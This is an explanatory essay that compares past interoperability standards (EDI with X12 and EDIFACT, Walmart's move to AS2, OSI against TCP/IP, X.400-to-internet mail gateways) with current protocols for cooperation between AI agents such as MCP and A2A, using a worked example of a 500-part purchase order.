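# What past interoperability standards battles suggest about protocols for cooperation between AI agents

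## What two agents must agree on before they can cooperate

Interoperability is the ability of computer systems built by different people to exchange information and use it. It depends on protocols, which are rules for the form and order of the messages two systems send each other and for what each message obliges the receiver to do. Companies have tried to write such rules for purchase orders since the late 1960s, and network engineers, hospitals and governments have tried to write their own. Since 2024, software companies have been writing them for AI agents. The best known are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an AI application to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A), which lets one agent find another, hand it a task and receive the result.

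*Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 18 agent protocols, defines an AI agent as a program that perceives its environment, makes decisions and takes actions in pursuit of a goal. Most current agents run on a large language model, so they can work from plain-language instructions where older software needed a fixed script. One obvious plan for getting agents with different owners to cooperate is a small common standard, plus adapters (software that translates) for whatever does not fit it. Whether that is enough depends on how much two agents have to agree on, which is quite a lot even for a single purchase.

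### An order for 500 parts

A buyer's agent finds a seller it has never dealt with and asks the seller's agent for 500 parts at €4.00 each, delivered by 1 March. The seller's agent offers €4.20 and 12 March instead, and the buyer's agent accepts. The seller ships the parts and sends an invoice for €2,100. The parts arrive on 18 March, six days late. The agreed terms give the buyer 1% off the price for each day of delay, so the buyer now owes €1,974.

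For this to work, the two companies need to agree at four layers.

The lowest level is transport. Messages have to reach the right address, come from a sender whose identity the receiver can check, and count only once even if they are sent twice. If the connection drops just after the buyer's agent accepts an offer, and the agent resends its acceptance to be safe, the seller should not double the order and ship 1,000 parts.

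The agents must also agree on a message format, including which field holds the price and how to write a date. A program that expects the month first will read "12/03" as 3 December, even if the sender meant 12 March.

The agents must also agree on what the fields mean, since both could read every field without error and still interpret the order differently. They need to know whether 500 refers to pieces or boxes, whether €4.20 includes tax, and whether 12 March is the day the parts leave the seller's warehouse or the day they reach the buyer. If it is the day they leave, a delivery on 18 March may not be late, in which case the €126 deduction doesn't apply.

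The top layer is process, meaning who owes what after each message. The agents must agree on whether the buyer can still accept the original terms once the seller has countered, how long the counter-offer stands, and whether "accepted" binds both companies or the seller must confirm first. *From Conversations to Commitments* (Eberhardt and Habiba, 2026) works through a case of this kind, in which an airline's agent books hotel rooms for stranded passengers, and lists what an accepted offer does not prove. It does not prove that the agent had authority to spend the money, that the supplier set the stock aside, or that an earlier compliance check covered the accepted terms, since the seller may have revised them after the check. Two parties can also hold identical records of a deal and interpret the obligation differently.

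Deals can also change after agents agree to them. In an experiment in *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents* (2026), agents for a buyer, a supplier and a logistics firm started from a request for 100 units and agreed on 75, with a fixed route and deadline. After the buyer had inspected the first 20, the experiment cut the supplier's capacity and closed the route. If a protocol only has messages for "offer" and "accept", the agents have no standard way to work out what the supplier now owes.

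Others divide the layers differently. *Achieving Technical Interoperability* (van der Veer and Wiles, 2008), a white paper from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, describes technical, syntactical, semantic and organisational interoperability, which is close to the division used here. The European Commission's *Interoperability layers*, written for public services, combines format with meaning and adds a legal layer on top, because agencies in different countries work under different laws. Tolk, Turnitsa and Diallo (2006) use six layers for connecting computer simulations. The exact number of layers matters less than how they depend on each other. In all these schemes, an upper layer is of no use until the ones below it work, but it can still fail when they do.

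Faults are also harder to notice at the higher layers. Van der Veer and Wiles reduce non-interoperability to three complaints: "Where are you?", "What did you say?" and "Why did you do that?" A transport fault is usually obvious at once, because nothing arrives. A badly formatted message often triggers an error. But if a buyer orders 500 boxes when they wanted 500 pieces, the order goes through normally and nobody notices the mistake until the delivery arrives.

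In ordinary business, people catch errors of this kind. Van der Veer and Wiles treat semantic interoperability as a matter of human interpretation and leave it, along with organisational interoperability, outside the scope of their paper. That was reasonable in 2008, when a clerk who saw an odd quantity could call to check. With an agent at each end, there may be no clerk, which is the main reason agents reopen an old problem. Eberhardt and Habiba point out that negotiation between organisations, and the need to hold someone accountable for it, are not new; agents add more of these exchanges, with less supervision of each.

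The new protocols are weakest at a job clerks used to do, which is clarifying what a request meant. Yuan and colleagues scored 18 protocols on nine features, mainly from the official specifications rather than from running software. At least twelve define message schemas outright, but only a few, including A2A, explicitly support asking about an ambiguous request. Developers fill the gap with prompts, wrappers and one-off translation code, which the next partner then has to discover. Agents that exchange messages without errors can still negotiate badly, and *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports no known prior work that checks whether negotiations over MCP and A2A are strategically sound.

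Agents may, however, need less agreement in advance than earlier order-processing programs did, because a language model can ask "pieces or boxes?" in plain English and understand the answer. It may also guess instead of asking, and continue with the order. Cooperation between agents that have no prior connection is also still mostly a future possibility. *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)* (Dougherty, 2026), a September post on a software developer's blog, describes A2A's use as low and notes that advanced multi-agent work still happens on a single machine. This is one developer's impression, but Dougherty likes the protocol and builds tools for it.

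### Standards, options and tests

A core standard is the small part of a standard that every implementation must support. For purchase orders, it might cover the item, quantity, price and date. Two implementations can both follow the standard and still differ on anything outside the core.

An extension is an optional addition that a partner may not understand. Suppose the 1%-a-day deduction is in an extension. The buyer's agent includes it, but the seller's software does not recognise the field and skips it, so both sides believe they have a deal when they have accepted different terms. It is safer to let the sender mark an extension as essential, so that a receiver that cannot process it must refuse the order, but then the two companies cannot trade until one of them changes its software.

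If a standard has ten features that an implementer may include or leave out, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different ways to comply with it. *Variability in Specifications*, a note from the web standards body W3C, states the general rule that "variability complicates interoperability" (Hazaël-Massieux and Rosenthal, 2005). The usual remedy is a profile, a document that narrows a general standard for one use or one country by fixing which options are required. A profile for car parts might make the late-delivery clause compulsory and require all prices to be stated before tax. If it settles all ten options, there is only one way to comply within that industry. Across industries, profiles can make matters worse, since a car-parts system and an aircraft-parts system may both follow the standard and still be unable to work together. Hazaël-Massieux and Rosenthal think profiles are often worth this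 drawback when the full standard is too big for most implementers to adopt whole.

A conformance test checks one implementation against the specification, while an interoperability test checks whether two implementations work together. Van der Veer and Wiles explain that neither can replace the other. A conformance test gives the tester close control, including the chance to provoke errors on purpose, but a component that passes may not work with others. Two products that do work together may both be breaking the standard in the same way, so their success doesn't show that either will work with a third. Conformance testing alone offers reasonable assurance when the specification has no optional features, according to *Pillar 2 Interoperability events* from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, but few specifications meet that condition.

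Conformance tests are also limited to checking what the specification states, as the US standards institute NIST points out. If the specification for orders doesn't cover late delivery, no conformance test will detect that the buyer's system deducts 1% a day while the seller's sends a reminder for the full €2,100.

### Counting adapters

When two companies already use different formats, an adapter can translate between them. Economists call this a converter, and network engineers call it a gateway. When there are many formats, pairing adapters with a common standard can reduce the number of adapters needed.

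Suppose *n* companies each keep orders in their own format and each wants to trade with all the others. Each company needs a two-way adapter for each of the *n* − 1 other formats. Two companies share each adapter, so the total is *n*(*n* − 1)/2. If every company instead translates between its own format and one common format, they need only *n* adapters.

| Formats | Adapters if joined in pairs | Adapters with a common format |
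|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 20 | 190 | 20 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 100 |

Writing an adapter for each pair of formats takes as much work as adopting a common format when there are three formats. With only two, the common format takes more work. The difference is greatest for a newcomer, since the 101st company needs 100 new adapters under the pairwise method but only one with a common format. *Canonical Data Model*, a reference page for software engineers from Enterprise Integration Patterns, makes the same argument but counts one-way translators, so its figures are twice as large. For six applications, it counts 30 translators under the pairwise method and 12 with a common format.

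It's a good argument, and it is also a bit too good, because the count leaves out several things that matter in practice.

The figure of 4,950 adapters for 100 companies assumes that every company trades with every other. If each has only four partners, joining them in pairs takes 200 adapters, which is twice as many as a common format needs rather than about fifty times as many. A company that already knows its four partners may reasonably decide to leave things as they are. The larger figure applies when companies want to be able to deal with strangers, as the more ambitious plans for agents assume they will.

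Counting adapters also leaves out how many times each message must be translated. A direct adapter translates an order for 500 parts once, from the buyer's format into the seller's. Using a common format adds a second translation, because the order must be converted into that format and then out of it, and each step can lose information. If both companies' systems have a field for "partial delivery allowed" but the common format does not, the common route drops information that a direct adapter would have kept. The designers can add the field, but the standard will grow large if they keep adding fields whenever somebody needs one.

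A common format also needs less upkeep. Suppose each of the 100 formats changes once a year. If the formats are joined in pairs, each change breaks up to 99 adapters, which means up to 9,900 repairs a year. With a common format there are 100 repairs, plus another 100 in any year when the common format itself changes. But a common format concentrates the risk, because one revision to it gives all 100 companies work at the same time, and those that put it off may lose contact with those that do not. Ghumare's *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1* reports that version 1.0 of A2A, fixed in March 2026, left almost every guide from 2025 "wrong at the field level", including one of Ghumare's own.

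Adapters can translate formats and, with effort, meanings. They can turn "12/03" into "2027-03-12", and boxes into pieces if someone supplies the number per box. But they cannot supply an obligation that one side does not have. If the seller's company has no procedure for late-delivery deductions, an adapter has nothing to translate the buyer's 1% deduction into, and the two companies have to settle the matter themselves. A common standard with adapters should therefore work best at the lower layers, format and meaning, and run into trouble at the process layer.

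### Four questions for any standard

That expectation needs checking against what happened to real standards. A standard works if it achieves interoperability in practice, meaning that independent systems exchange messages and act on them correctly, without engineering work for each new partner. Four questions help determine whether a standard has achieved this.

1. Can strangers connect without bilateral engineering? Bilateral engineering is the work two organisations do only for each other, such as agreeing on codes, writing a mapping and running trial messages. If the buyer's and seller's technicians need six weeks of it before the first order for 500 parts, the standard has made their job easier but has not made them interoperable.

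2. Does the receiver's software act correctly on the content? The European Commission's phrase for the goal is "what is sent is what is understood". The test here is slightly harsher, because the seller's system also has to do the right thing, in this case reserve 500 parts for 12 March. If an employee prints the order and types it in again, the answer is no.

3. What share of eligible exchanges uses the standard? Eligible exchanges are the ones it was written for. Membership lists, downloads and product announcements do not answer this, although they are much easier to find. Thaler and Aboba (2008), in *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, a study for the Internet's standards community, separate three ways to fail: nobody builds the protocol into mainstream products, or the products exist and nobody switches the protocol on, or it is on and nothing uses it.

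4. Does it survive new versions and independent implementations? Two teams that work only from the written specification will find ambiguities that a single shared code library hides. New versions are a separate trial, since the parts of a protocol meant to handle them get little real use until one arrives.

A standard can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. Thaler and Aboba's list of successes includes DHCP, which gives a computer its address when it joins a network. DHCP scores very high on the third question because it is used nearly everywhere, but that use is mostly inside single organisations, so its success is little evidence about how strangers do business.

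Thaler and Aboba would wait five to ten years before declaring an average protocol a failure, since every protocol begins with no implementations, deployment or use. By that rule, MCP could not be declared a failure before 2029, or A2A before 2030.

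## 1968 to 2002: Companies exchange orders electronically

Electronic data interchange (EDI) is the exchange of orders, invoices and similar documents between the computers of different companies. Before EDI, one company would type an order into its computer, print it and mail it, and the other company would type it in again.

Transport companies were early users because a carrier wants to know what a cargo contains before it arrives. Edward Guilbert learned this as traffic manager of the Berlin Airlift, according to *Awards*, a history page from X12, the body that now maintains the American standards. In the 1960s, while at the chemical company DuPont, Guilbert wrote a set of electronic messages for exchanging cargo details with one carrier, Chemical Leaman Tank Lines. Other companies made similar private arrangements, and they often defined the same item in conflicting ways.

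In 1968 a group of railroads, airlines, truckers and shipping lines formed the Transportation Data Coordinating Committee to write common rules. Its members first thought that they needed common codes and that everything else would follow. Codes were not enough, because a computer could recognize the code for "pounds" and still be unable to identify which number in a message was a weight. The committee's first manual, which Earl Bass assembled in July 1975, therefore added a grammar. A data element is a single item, such as a quantity or a date. A segment is a group of elements in a fixed order, and a transaction set is a whole document built from segments. The manual had 189 elements, 68 segments and 45 transaction sets, and American electronic data interchange (EDI) still uses this structure.

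The American National Standards Institute assigned a committee called X12 to develop standards for business documents in general. *Guidelines for the Evaluation of Electronic Data Interchange Products* (Garguilo and Markovitz, 1996), a NIST guide, dates this to 1979, though X12 says the institute accredited it in 1977. Europe had its own standard. A United Nations working party drew on both to create a single international family of standards, EDIFACT, and the International Organization for Standardization adopted its syntax in 1987.

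The attempt to unify X12 and EDIFACT left both in use. Both define a purchase order, but their data elements do not match one to one, and Garguilo and Markovitz considered direct interoperation between the two standards "impractical, if not impossible". The X12 committee decided to adopt the EDIFACT syntax. Many X12 users objected that switching would cost money and bring little benefit, which was true for any company whose partners already used X12. In February 1995 the committee voted to continue developing both, and to vote again every three years. X12 remains the usual choice in the United States, where health insurers also use it for claims, and EDIFACT is more common elsewhere.

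### The 500-part order in X12

X12 gives each type of document a number, and a purchase order is an 850. Here is the order for 500 parts at €4.00, for delivery by 1 March, with the names and addresses left out. It is modeled on X12's *Example 01*, a sample order for aircraft parts.

| Segment | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `ST*850*0001~` | Start of a purchase order, control number 0001 |
| `BEG*00*SA*7001**20270201~` | Original stand-alone order, number 7001, dated 1 February 2027 |
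| `CUR*BY*EUR~` | The buyer's currency is the euro |
| `DTM*002*20270301~` | Requested delivery date, 1 March 2027 |
| `PO1*1*500*EA*4*PE*MG*AB-500~` | Line 1: 500 pieces at 4 each, manufacturer's part number AB-500 |
| `CTT*1~` | The order has one line |
| `AMT*TT*2000~` | Total amount, 2,000 |
| `SE*8*0001~` | End of document 0001, which has eight segments |

Asterisks separate the elements, and a tilde ends each segment. The codes remove several ambiguities from the order. EA means single pieces, while BX would mean boxes. The code 002 marks the date as the requested delivery date, while 010 would mark it as the requested shipping date. The fragment doesn't show whether the €4 includes tax, and it leaves out the deduction of 1% a day for lateness.

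The seller sends its counter-offer of €4.20 and 12 March back as an 855, a purchase order acknowledgment. In X12's *Example 02*, a supplier answers an order with a lower price, a later date and a smaller quantity. The code at the top of the reply means "accepted with detail and changes", but the supplier puts the order on hold until the buyer responds. The buyer then sends an 860, a change request, either to accept the changes or to cancel. So companies could use X12 for at least one round of bargaining, but they did not have to. The sample 850 for aircraft parts includes a code that means the order needs no acknowledgment.

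When the parts leave the warehouse, the seller sends an 856 ship notice. According to DLA's *Ship Notice/Manifest*, a US defence buyer's guide, this notice can list the contents, packaging and carrier. The seller then sends an 810 invoice for €2,100, which repeats the order number so that the buyer's software can match the invoice to the order.

Each of these documents can also trigger a 997, the functional acknowledgment, which is the message newcomers are most likely to misread. In X12's *Example 04*, a supplier receives three orders in one batch and answers with a single 997. The first order gets the code A, for "accepted". The second gets R, for "rejected", because one of its date segments contains an invalid code, and the third gets R because it contains a segment the supplier's program does not recognise. Nobody has looked at the price or checked the stock for any of these orders.

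The wording of the standard, which Stedi's *EDI 997 Functional Acknowledgment* reproduces, is explicit about this. A 997 reports the result of a syntax check. It does not cover what the document means or whether the receiver is able to do what the sender wants. A buyer who gets an A back knows that the order for 500 parts arrived in readable form, and a mistaken order for 500,000 would have earned the same A. (Nobody acknowledges a 997, since the two computers would then go on acknowledging each other forever.)

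### Every large buyer writes a guide

X12 leaves many choices to its users. In the 843, a supplier's reply to a request for a quotation, the price can go at the top of the document or beside each item, and a program that checks only one place will miss a price in the other. Industries published implementation conventions, another name for profiles, to settle these choices. Garguilo and Markovitz describe the set that the US government published for its suppliers so that every federal agency would interpret a bid the same way.

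Large companies then wrote their own guides. One buyer's rules for the 810 invoice, in Stedi's *X12 810 Invoice*, limit invoice numbers to 12 characters and forbid suppliers to reuse a number within 36 months. A retailer's guide in TrueCommerce's *810 V. 005010 Implementation Guide* allows up to 22 characters in the same field. A seller with 15-character invoice numbers can satisfy the retailer but not the first buyer, although both use X12. Target requires a separate ship notice for each destination, according to ECGrid's *Target 856*. None of these rules is unreasonable, but a supplier to 30 retailers may have to read 30 guides and test against each one.

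Which company's guide applies depends largely on which company needs the other more. Iacovou, Benbasat and Dexter (1995) note in *Electronic Data Interchange and Small Organizations* that large car makers and department store chains threatened to drop suppliers that would not adopt EDI. A big enough seller can also set terms for its customers. The ship notice guide from the manufacturer 3M (2024) offers one version of the document and rules out customer-specific requirements.

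### Mailboxes and translators

The X12 and EDIFACT standards do not specify how a document travels. In the mid-1990s trading partners seldom connected directly. Each paid a value-added network (VAN), a private carrier that kept an electronic mailbox for every subscriber. A company's computer dialled in, left its outgoing orders and collected whatever was waiting. Because the VAN handled differences in hardware and line protocols, two companies could exchange documents without compatible equipment.

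Some VANs passed messages to each other and some did not. Garguilo and Markovitz warn that a company whose partners used unconnected networks had to connect to several. VANs also had no standard set of commands for dialling in, so a script that worked with one could fail with another.

Each company used a translation program as an adapter. The buyer's ordering software wrote a plain file, which the translator converted to X12. The seller's translator then converted the X12 back into a file for the seller's software. Someone at each company had to map the fields in its files to X12 elements. Better translators stored the standard in tables, so when a new release of X12 came out, companies could load new tables instead of rewriting the program.

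This worked, which supports the idea of a common format with adapters. It also shows that one adapter per company may not be enough. Garguilo and Markovitz describe a company that might need two versions of X12 and two of EDIFACT to trade with four partners. When each partner's guide also differs, the company has one translator and a growing collection of maps, one for each important customer. The common format made each map easier to write, but companies still needed the maps.

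### The contract behind the messages

Companies wanted assurance that courts would enforce an order that existed only as data, because American sales law had grown up around signed paper. Lawyers recommended that two companies sign a trading partner agreement before exchanging orders electronically. *The commercial use of electronic data interchange* (Baum, Boss and colleagues, 1990) presented a model agreement for the American Bar Association, and signNow's *Fill and Sign the Electronic Commerce & Electronic Data Interchange Form* reprints it with its commentary.

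Under the model agreement, each company adopts a code as its signature and agrees that the code is enough to show who sent a document. An appendix lists the documents the two companies will exchange, the standard and release they will use, and which reply counts as acceptance. A document has no effect until it reaches a computer the receiver has named. This differs from the older rule for letters, under which an acceptance could bind both sides as soon as someone posted it.

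The commentary works through several cases, including the 997 problem. In that case, a buyer sends an order and the seller returns a functional acknowledgment, but there is no contract because the seller never sends the purchase order acknowledgment that the appendix requires. In another case, the order is missing a price. The seller returns a functional acknowledgment that points out the gap but then sends an acceptance anyway, which creates a contract whose price the law has to supply.

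The model agreement also covers a buyer that has never ordered more than 200 pencils and sends an order for 200,000. The order does not count as a garbled message, because the text is legible. The seller's protection is the chance to review the order before accepting it. The same would apply to an order for 500 boxes instead of 500 pieces. This protection depends on a person or program actually reviewing the order.

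The parties could write terms such as the deduction for lateness into the appendix or attach their usual printed forms. The model allows for conflicts between the two companies' forms and leaves the companies to settle any dispute as they would have on paper. EDI therefore transmitted the order without settling its terms. Many firms did not want to negotiate even this much. *Trading partner agreements*, a manual from the software vendor Infor, describes companies as slow to adopt such contracts.

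### Walmart changes the transport

By 2002 companies could send the same documents more cheaply over the internet. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, had approved a protocol called AS2. It sends an encrypted, digitally signed EDI file directly from one company's server to another's, and the receiver can return a signed receipt. But AS2 and related protocols carried less than 10% of EDI traffic, against a forecast of 40% for that year, according to an analyst quoted in IT World Canada's *Wal-Mart chooses IP for data exchange*. VANs still carried most of the rest.

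Then Walmart told its 14,000 suppliers to move to AS2 within a year (eWeek, *A New Shipping Route*, 2002). It hired IBM and Sterling Commerce to help 8,000 of them, with IBM's VAN as a backup (fscavo, *Wal-mart still pushing its suppliers to Internet EDI*, 2002). By November 2003, more than 98% of Walmart's EDI exchanges with suppliers ran over AS2 (Zimmerman, *To Sell Goods To Wal-Mart, Get on the Net*, Wall Street Journal, 2003).

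Zimmerman describes the effect on two suppliers. Staff at Candor Hosiery Mills, a sock maker, had spent six hours a day receiving Walmart's data over a dial-up modem, and had to restart a transmission if the line dropped. The cosmetics company Coty, which made 30% to 40% of its sales to Walmart, got about six weeks' notice. It bought a system for about $22,000, and savings on long-distance charges of $1,000 to $5,000 a month nearly covered the price within six months. Some large retailers, including Home Depot and Lowe's, also came to require AS2.

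The speed owes a lot to Walmart's size, but also to how little suppliers had to change. Progressive Grocer's *Wal-Mart Selects IBM to Help with Web-enabled EDI Application* makes clear that AS2 carried the traditional documents. A supplier could therefore replace its modem and keep its 850s, its maps and its copy of Walmart's guide. But changing the transport could also affect the contract between partners. A gas-industry proposal for adopting AS2, hosted by ERCOT (2013), includes a review of the standard trading partner agreement so that partners could agree to use signed receipts.

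### EDI and the four questions

Under EDI, companies new to each other mostly could not connect without custom technical work for each pair, even after the move to the internet. For transport alone, Coty paid about $1,000 for each additional company that connected to it over AS2, though the price fell as more joined. In *Binary trading relations and the limits of EDI standards*, Damsgaard and Truex (2000) argue that partners also face a more basic difficulty, because EDI is like a language and its standard forms take on local meanings as two partners use them. They think no standard can become an "Esperanto of institutional communication", and they recommend standardising a basic grammar and letting partners adapt it.

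The buyers' guides are good evidence that usage was local, but weaker evidence that each pair of companies worked it out together. Walmart chose one set of conventions instead of negotiating with each of its 14,000 suppliers, and the suppliers learned it. In practice, EDI usage clustered around large companies, and a company that already traded with one of them still had work to do before it could trade with the next.

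The receiving software acts correctly only if someone has connected it to the rest of the business, as Chrysler had. *Business Value of Information Technology* (Mukhopadhyay, Kekre and Kalathur, 1995) used a decade of performance data from Chrysler's assembly centres to estimate how much the company saved by exchanging information better with its suppliers. The study controlled for production volume, the mix and complexity of the cars, and engineering changes. The estimated saving was about $60 per vehicle. Including the savings from preparing and sending documents electronically, the total was over $100 per vehicle, or $220 million a year across the company. The study does not show what the suppliers gained.

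In 1993, Iacovou and colleagues interviewed managers at seven suppliers to the government of British Columbia, each with fewer than 200 employees. Only two could use EDI. Of the other five, the three that depended heavily on government sales were willing to adopt it, and the two that depended less on them were reluctant. All five planned to run EDI on a separate personal computer, print the messages and process them by hand. A basic connection could cost a few hundred dollars, but linking EDI to a firm's other software could cost more than $10,000.

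Seven firms are a small sample, and these five were describing plans. Still, the result shows a weakness in any count of EDI users, which would not distinguish a supplier that prints every order from one whose software reserves the stock. In one of the two working systems, the difference was that an office furniture retailer bought 60% of its goods from one manufacturer, which paid for installation, maintenance and training. The retailer's salespeople made layout designs that became orders automatically, and the retailer needed fewer order clerks.

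The share of eligible exchanges that use EDI is harder to establish. Turner (1995) found reports of widespread adoption in the United States but little use in Europe. Reliable figures for the share of trade that uses X12 and EDIFACT today are scarce, partly because companies exchange the messages privately. Walmart's 98% is a share of the EDI it already had with its suppliers, so it measures the move to AS2, not how widely EDI is used. X12 is still in use, though. ERCOT (2024), the Texas grid operator, maintains an X12 invoice guide with a change log that goes back to 2001.

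EDI does best on independent implementations. Many vendors sold translators, and Walmart's suppliers could choose any AS2 product from a list of certified vendors, as Supermarket News reported. EDI does worse at moving users to new versions. The bar association's model recommended that partners use only the current release of a standard or the one before it. Yet 3M's 2024 ship notice guide supports only release 004010, which dates from the 1990s, while the retailer's invoice guide with the 22-character field uses the later 005010. A company gains little from a new release until its partners adopt it too, so old releases stay in use and translators have to support them all.

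## 1977 to 1995: Internet protocols compete with the official OSI standards

EDI users relied on private networks partly because computers from different makers were hard to connect directly. Two projects aimed to change that. Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) was the official one, backed by governments and most large computer companies. The other, TCP/IP, named after its two main protocols, came out of research for the US Defense Department, and the internet still runs on it.

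The Internet and OSI camps began as one group, as the historian Andrew Russell recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *OSI* (2013). In the early 1970s this group of American, British and French researchers favoured datagrams, packets of data that travel separately with no connection set up in advance. IBM and the telephone monopolies preferred virtual circuits, which set up a path through the network first, as a phone call does. In 1975 the researchers submitted a datagram protocol to the CCITT, the international telecommunications standards body, which rejected it as too risky. Vint Cerf, the group's chairman, left to develop TCP/IP at ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, while many of the others joined OSI.

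OSI began in 1977, when British representatives proposed a committee at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The committee first wrote a reference model that divides communication into seven layers, from cables at layer 1, through transport at layer 4, to applications such as email at layer 7. It published the model in 1984, and standards for email, directories, network management and much else followed. The computer engineers and the telephone engineers never settled their argument about datagrams and circuits, so OSI included both as options.

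TCP/IP specified much less. The Internet Protocol (IP) defines the format of a packet and its address. The network tries to deliver each packet but doesn't guarantee delivery. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) runs on the computers at either end, where it numbers the data, resends whatever goes missing and discards duplicate packets. It doesn't detect duplicate orders, so if the buyer's program sends the order for 500 parts twice, TCP delivers both. On 1 January 1983 ARPA stopped supporting the older protocol on its network, the ARPANET, and its contractors had to adopt TCP/IP to stay connected.

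### A rule about buying

None of this looked decisive at the time. In 1985 the US National Research Council recommended that the Defense Department move from TCP/IP to OSI, and the department agreed. In 1988 the Commerce Department issued a purchasing rule for all federal agencies, based on GOSIP, a profile that specified which OSI protocols they should ask for. NIST hoped the rule would give agencies more suppliers to choose from and encourage companies to make OSI products. Enforcement began on 15 August 1990, according to *GOSIP Overview*. That same month, *Explaining the Role of GOSIP* (Cerf and Mills, 1990) described how the internet's own engineers would integrate OSI into their network.

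Agencies bought OSI products but left most of them unopened, Tech Monitor reported as the government prepared to drop its GOSIP requirement. According to NIST, a federal panel had concluded that no single family of protocols met all the government's needs, and it advised agencies to consider technical and market factors as well as a protocol's status as a standard. The Federal Register (1995) announced in May that agencies no longer had to specify GOSIP.

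The US government was behind both the ARPANET switch and GOSIP, but the results differed. A computer that had not switched to TCP/IP in 1983 lost its connection, whereas an agency that bought OSI software in 1990 and never installed it could still reach the people it wanted to, because they were still on TCP/IP. Walmart's AS2 deadline worked more like the ARPANET switch, because suppliers needed to reach Walmart itself.

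### Why TCP/IP won

Tatipamula and Cerf's *What Lessons Can We Learn from the Internet for AI/ML Evolution?*, in Communications of the ACM, gives the usual explanation for the Internet protocols' success: simplicity, open standards and neutral governance. It recommends the same to builders of AI agents. Cerf helped design TCP/IP, so he is well placed to know but also has a stake in this account. Some parts of the explanation are better supported than others.

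TCP/IP had working software first. Rose and Cass (1987) observed in *ISO Transport Service on top of the TCP* that OSI's network and transport layers still needed so much work that few people were working on the layers above. In 1989 Brian Carpenter, an OSI supporter, gave a talk called "Is OSI Too Late?" and received a standing ovation. Yet OSI had some protection from competition, because the internet's subsidised backbone barred commercial traffic until 1992. In *OSI*, a mailing-list reply to Russell's article, Chiappa (2013) calls TCP/IP's head start in users "a Big Deal", because a bigger network lets each user reach more people.

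TCP/IP also beat IPX, a protocol from the software company Novell, and a head start over OSI doesn't explain that. Thaler and Aboba judge that IPX arguably had the better initial design. But IP had free code, which IPX lacked, because ARPA had paid for an implementation in Berkeley's version of the Unix operating system and other companies could build on it. OSI was at a disadvantage here too, because ISO sold its standards on paper, one copy at a time. Marc Levilion, an engineer at IBM France, told Russell that computing directors had to choose between something free that "you just have to load" and something more complete but expensive.

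Public funding mattered, but governments supported both sides. ARPA funded software that outsiders could use immediately, while GOSIP was meant to create demand for products that others still had to write.

At the lower layers, it is harder to credit TCP/IP's success to its small scope. OSI also had a datagram protocol, CLNP, and in 1992 several internet leaders recommended considering it as a replacement for IP. Rose and Cass thought TCP/IP offered essentially the same functions as OSI's network and transport layers. The problem was that OSI also offered circuits, so vendors had to choose between circuits and datagrams or support both. TCP/IP's smaller scope probably helped mostly by saving time and leaving fewer options.

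The claim about open process is close to backwards for the early years. ISO let any interested party take part, and IBM's delegates used their seats to steer disputes in IBM's favour. TCP/IP's designers worked within a small community of ARPA contractors. *A revolution in Internet point-of-view* (Crocker, 2026) quotes a message in which Andrew Sullivan summarises Russell's 2014 book as arguing that the designers had to satisfy only one customer, the Defense Department. *'Rough consensus and running code' and the Internet-OSI standards war* (Russell, 2006) dates the internet engineers' motto to 1992, nine years after the ARPANET switch.

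In the same year, the IETF's engineers revolted against their leaders over CLNP. Russell presents this as prejudice against anything from OSI. Crocker, who sat on the IETF's steering group, calls that a "gross mischaracterization" in *OSI* (2013). In Crocker's view, CLNP had a reasonable chance, and the engineers were angry at a board for choosing it before they had finished comparing the candidates.

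Thaler and Aboba's general ranking fits most of this. They put two factors first: meeting a real need, and incremental deployability, which means that early adopters benefit before everyone else has switched. Free code and open specifications become important when rivals are otherwise comparable. Technical quality and open maintenance matter little at first, though they may help a protocol stay successful. The ranking rests on eight case studies they picked to illustrate it, so it is informed judgement, not measurement. TCP/IP itself was not incrementally deployable, and ARPA could change every computer at once only because there were so few.

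### One email through a gateway

The case for a small core with adapters is clearest in email. Internet mail relied on two 1982 specifications from the internet community's numbered series, the Requests for Comments (RFCs). The first, RFC 822, defined a message as a few header lines, such as From, To and Subject, followed by plain text. The second, the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), defined how to send it. The sending computer gives a return address, the recipients and then the text, and the receiving computer answers each step with a code for success or failure.

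OSI's equivalent was X.400. Its 1984 version let a sender ask for delivery reports, receipts, different grades of delivery and an expiry date. The 1988 version added security services, including proof of delivery and protection against changes to the content.

Steve Kille, then at University College London, wrote rules for gateways between OSI mail (X.400) and Internet mail (RFC 822). In *Mapping between X.400 and RFC 822*, Kille (1986) wrote that it is always a bad idea to lose information, and he expected "no substantial changes" to the rules. Five more documents followed in twelve years, and the last, *MIXER* (Kille, 1998), is more than 140 pages long.

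Suppose a buyer at Widget, a company in Kille's examples, uses X.400 to send the order for 500 parts to a seller on the internet. The gateway has to translate the addresses first. An X.400 address is a list of labelled parts, such as country, carrier, organisation and surname. If the gateway has a table entry that matches Widget's X.400 address to its internet domain, the seller sees an order from `J.Linnimouth@Marketing.Widget.COM`. Without that entry, the gateway has to put all the labelled parts before the @ sign, and the buyer's address becomes something like `/I=J/S=Linnimouth/OU=Marketing/O=Widget/ADMD=BTT/C=TC/@gateway.example`. The X.400 field that holds the seller's address can't contain an @ sign, so `orders@seller.example` becomes `orders(a)seller.example`.

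Kille wanted a mapping between the two address formats that worked the same way everywhere and in both directions, but concluded that this was impossible. The formats were too different, and the organisations that assigned names in the two systems did not cooperate enough. Better gateway software could not fix the lack of cooperation.

The gateway then deals with whatever else the buyer asked for.

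| The buyer's X.400 message | Under the 1986 rules | Under the 1998 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Subject line | Kept | Kept |
| Covering note plus separate order form | Kept, but the structure is lost | Kept |
| Report when the message is delivered | The gateway sends it | The gateway sends it, or the seller's system if able |
| Notice that the seller's mail program has received it | Lost | Lost |
| Expiry date | Becomes a header line for a person to read | The same |
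| Latest acceptable delivery time | Not yet in X.400 | Becomes a header line that mail servers ignore |
| Proof of delivery, protection against changes | Not yet in X.400 | Lost |

The delivery report is the most likely to mislead. Under the 1986 rules, the gateway sent it, so the buyer could read "delivered" while the order was still on its way to the seller. The 997 acknowledgment in EDI can mislead in the same way.

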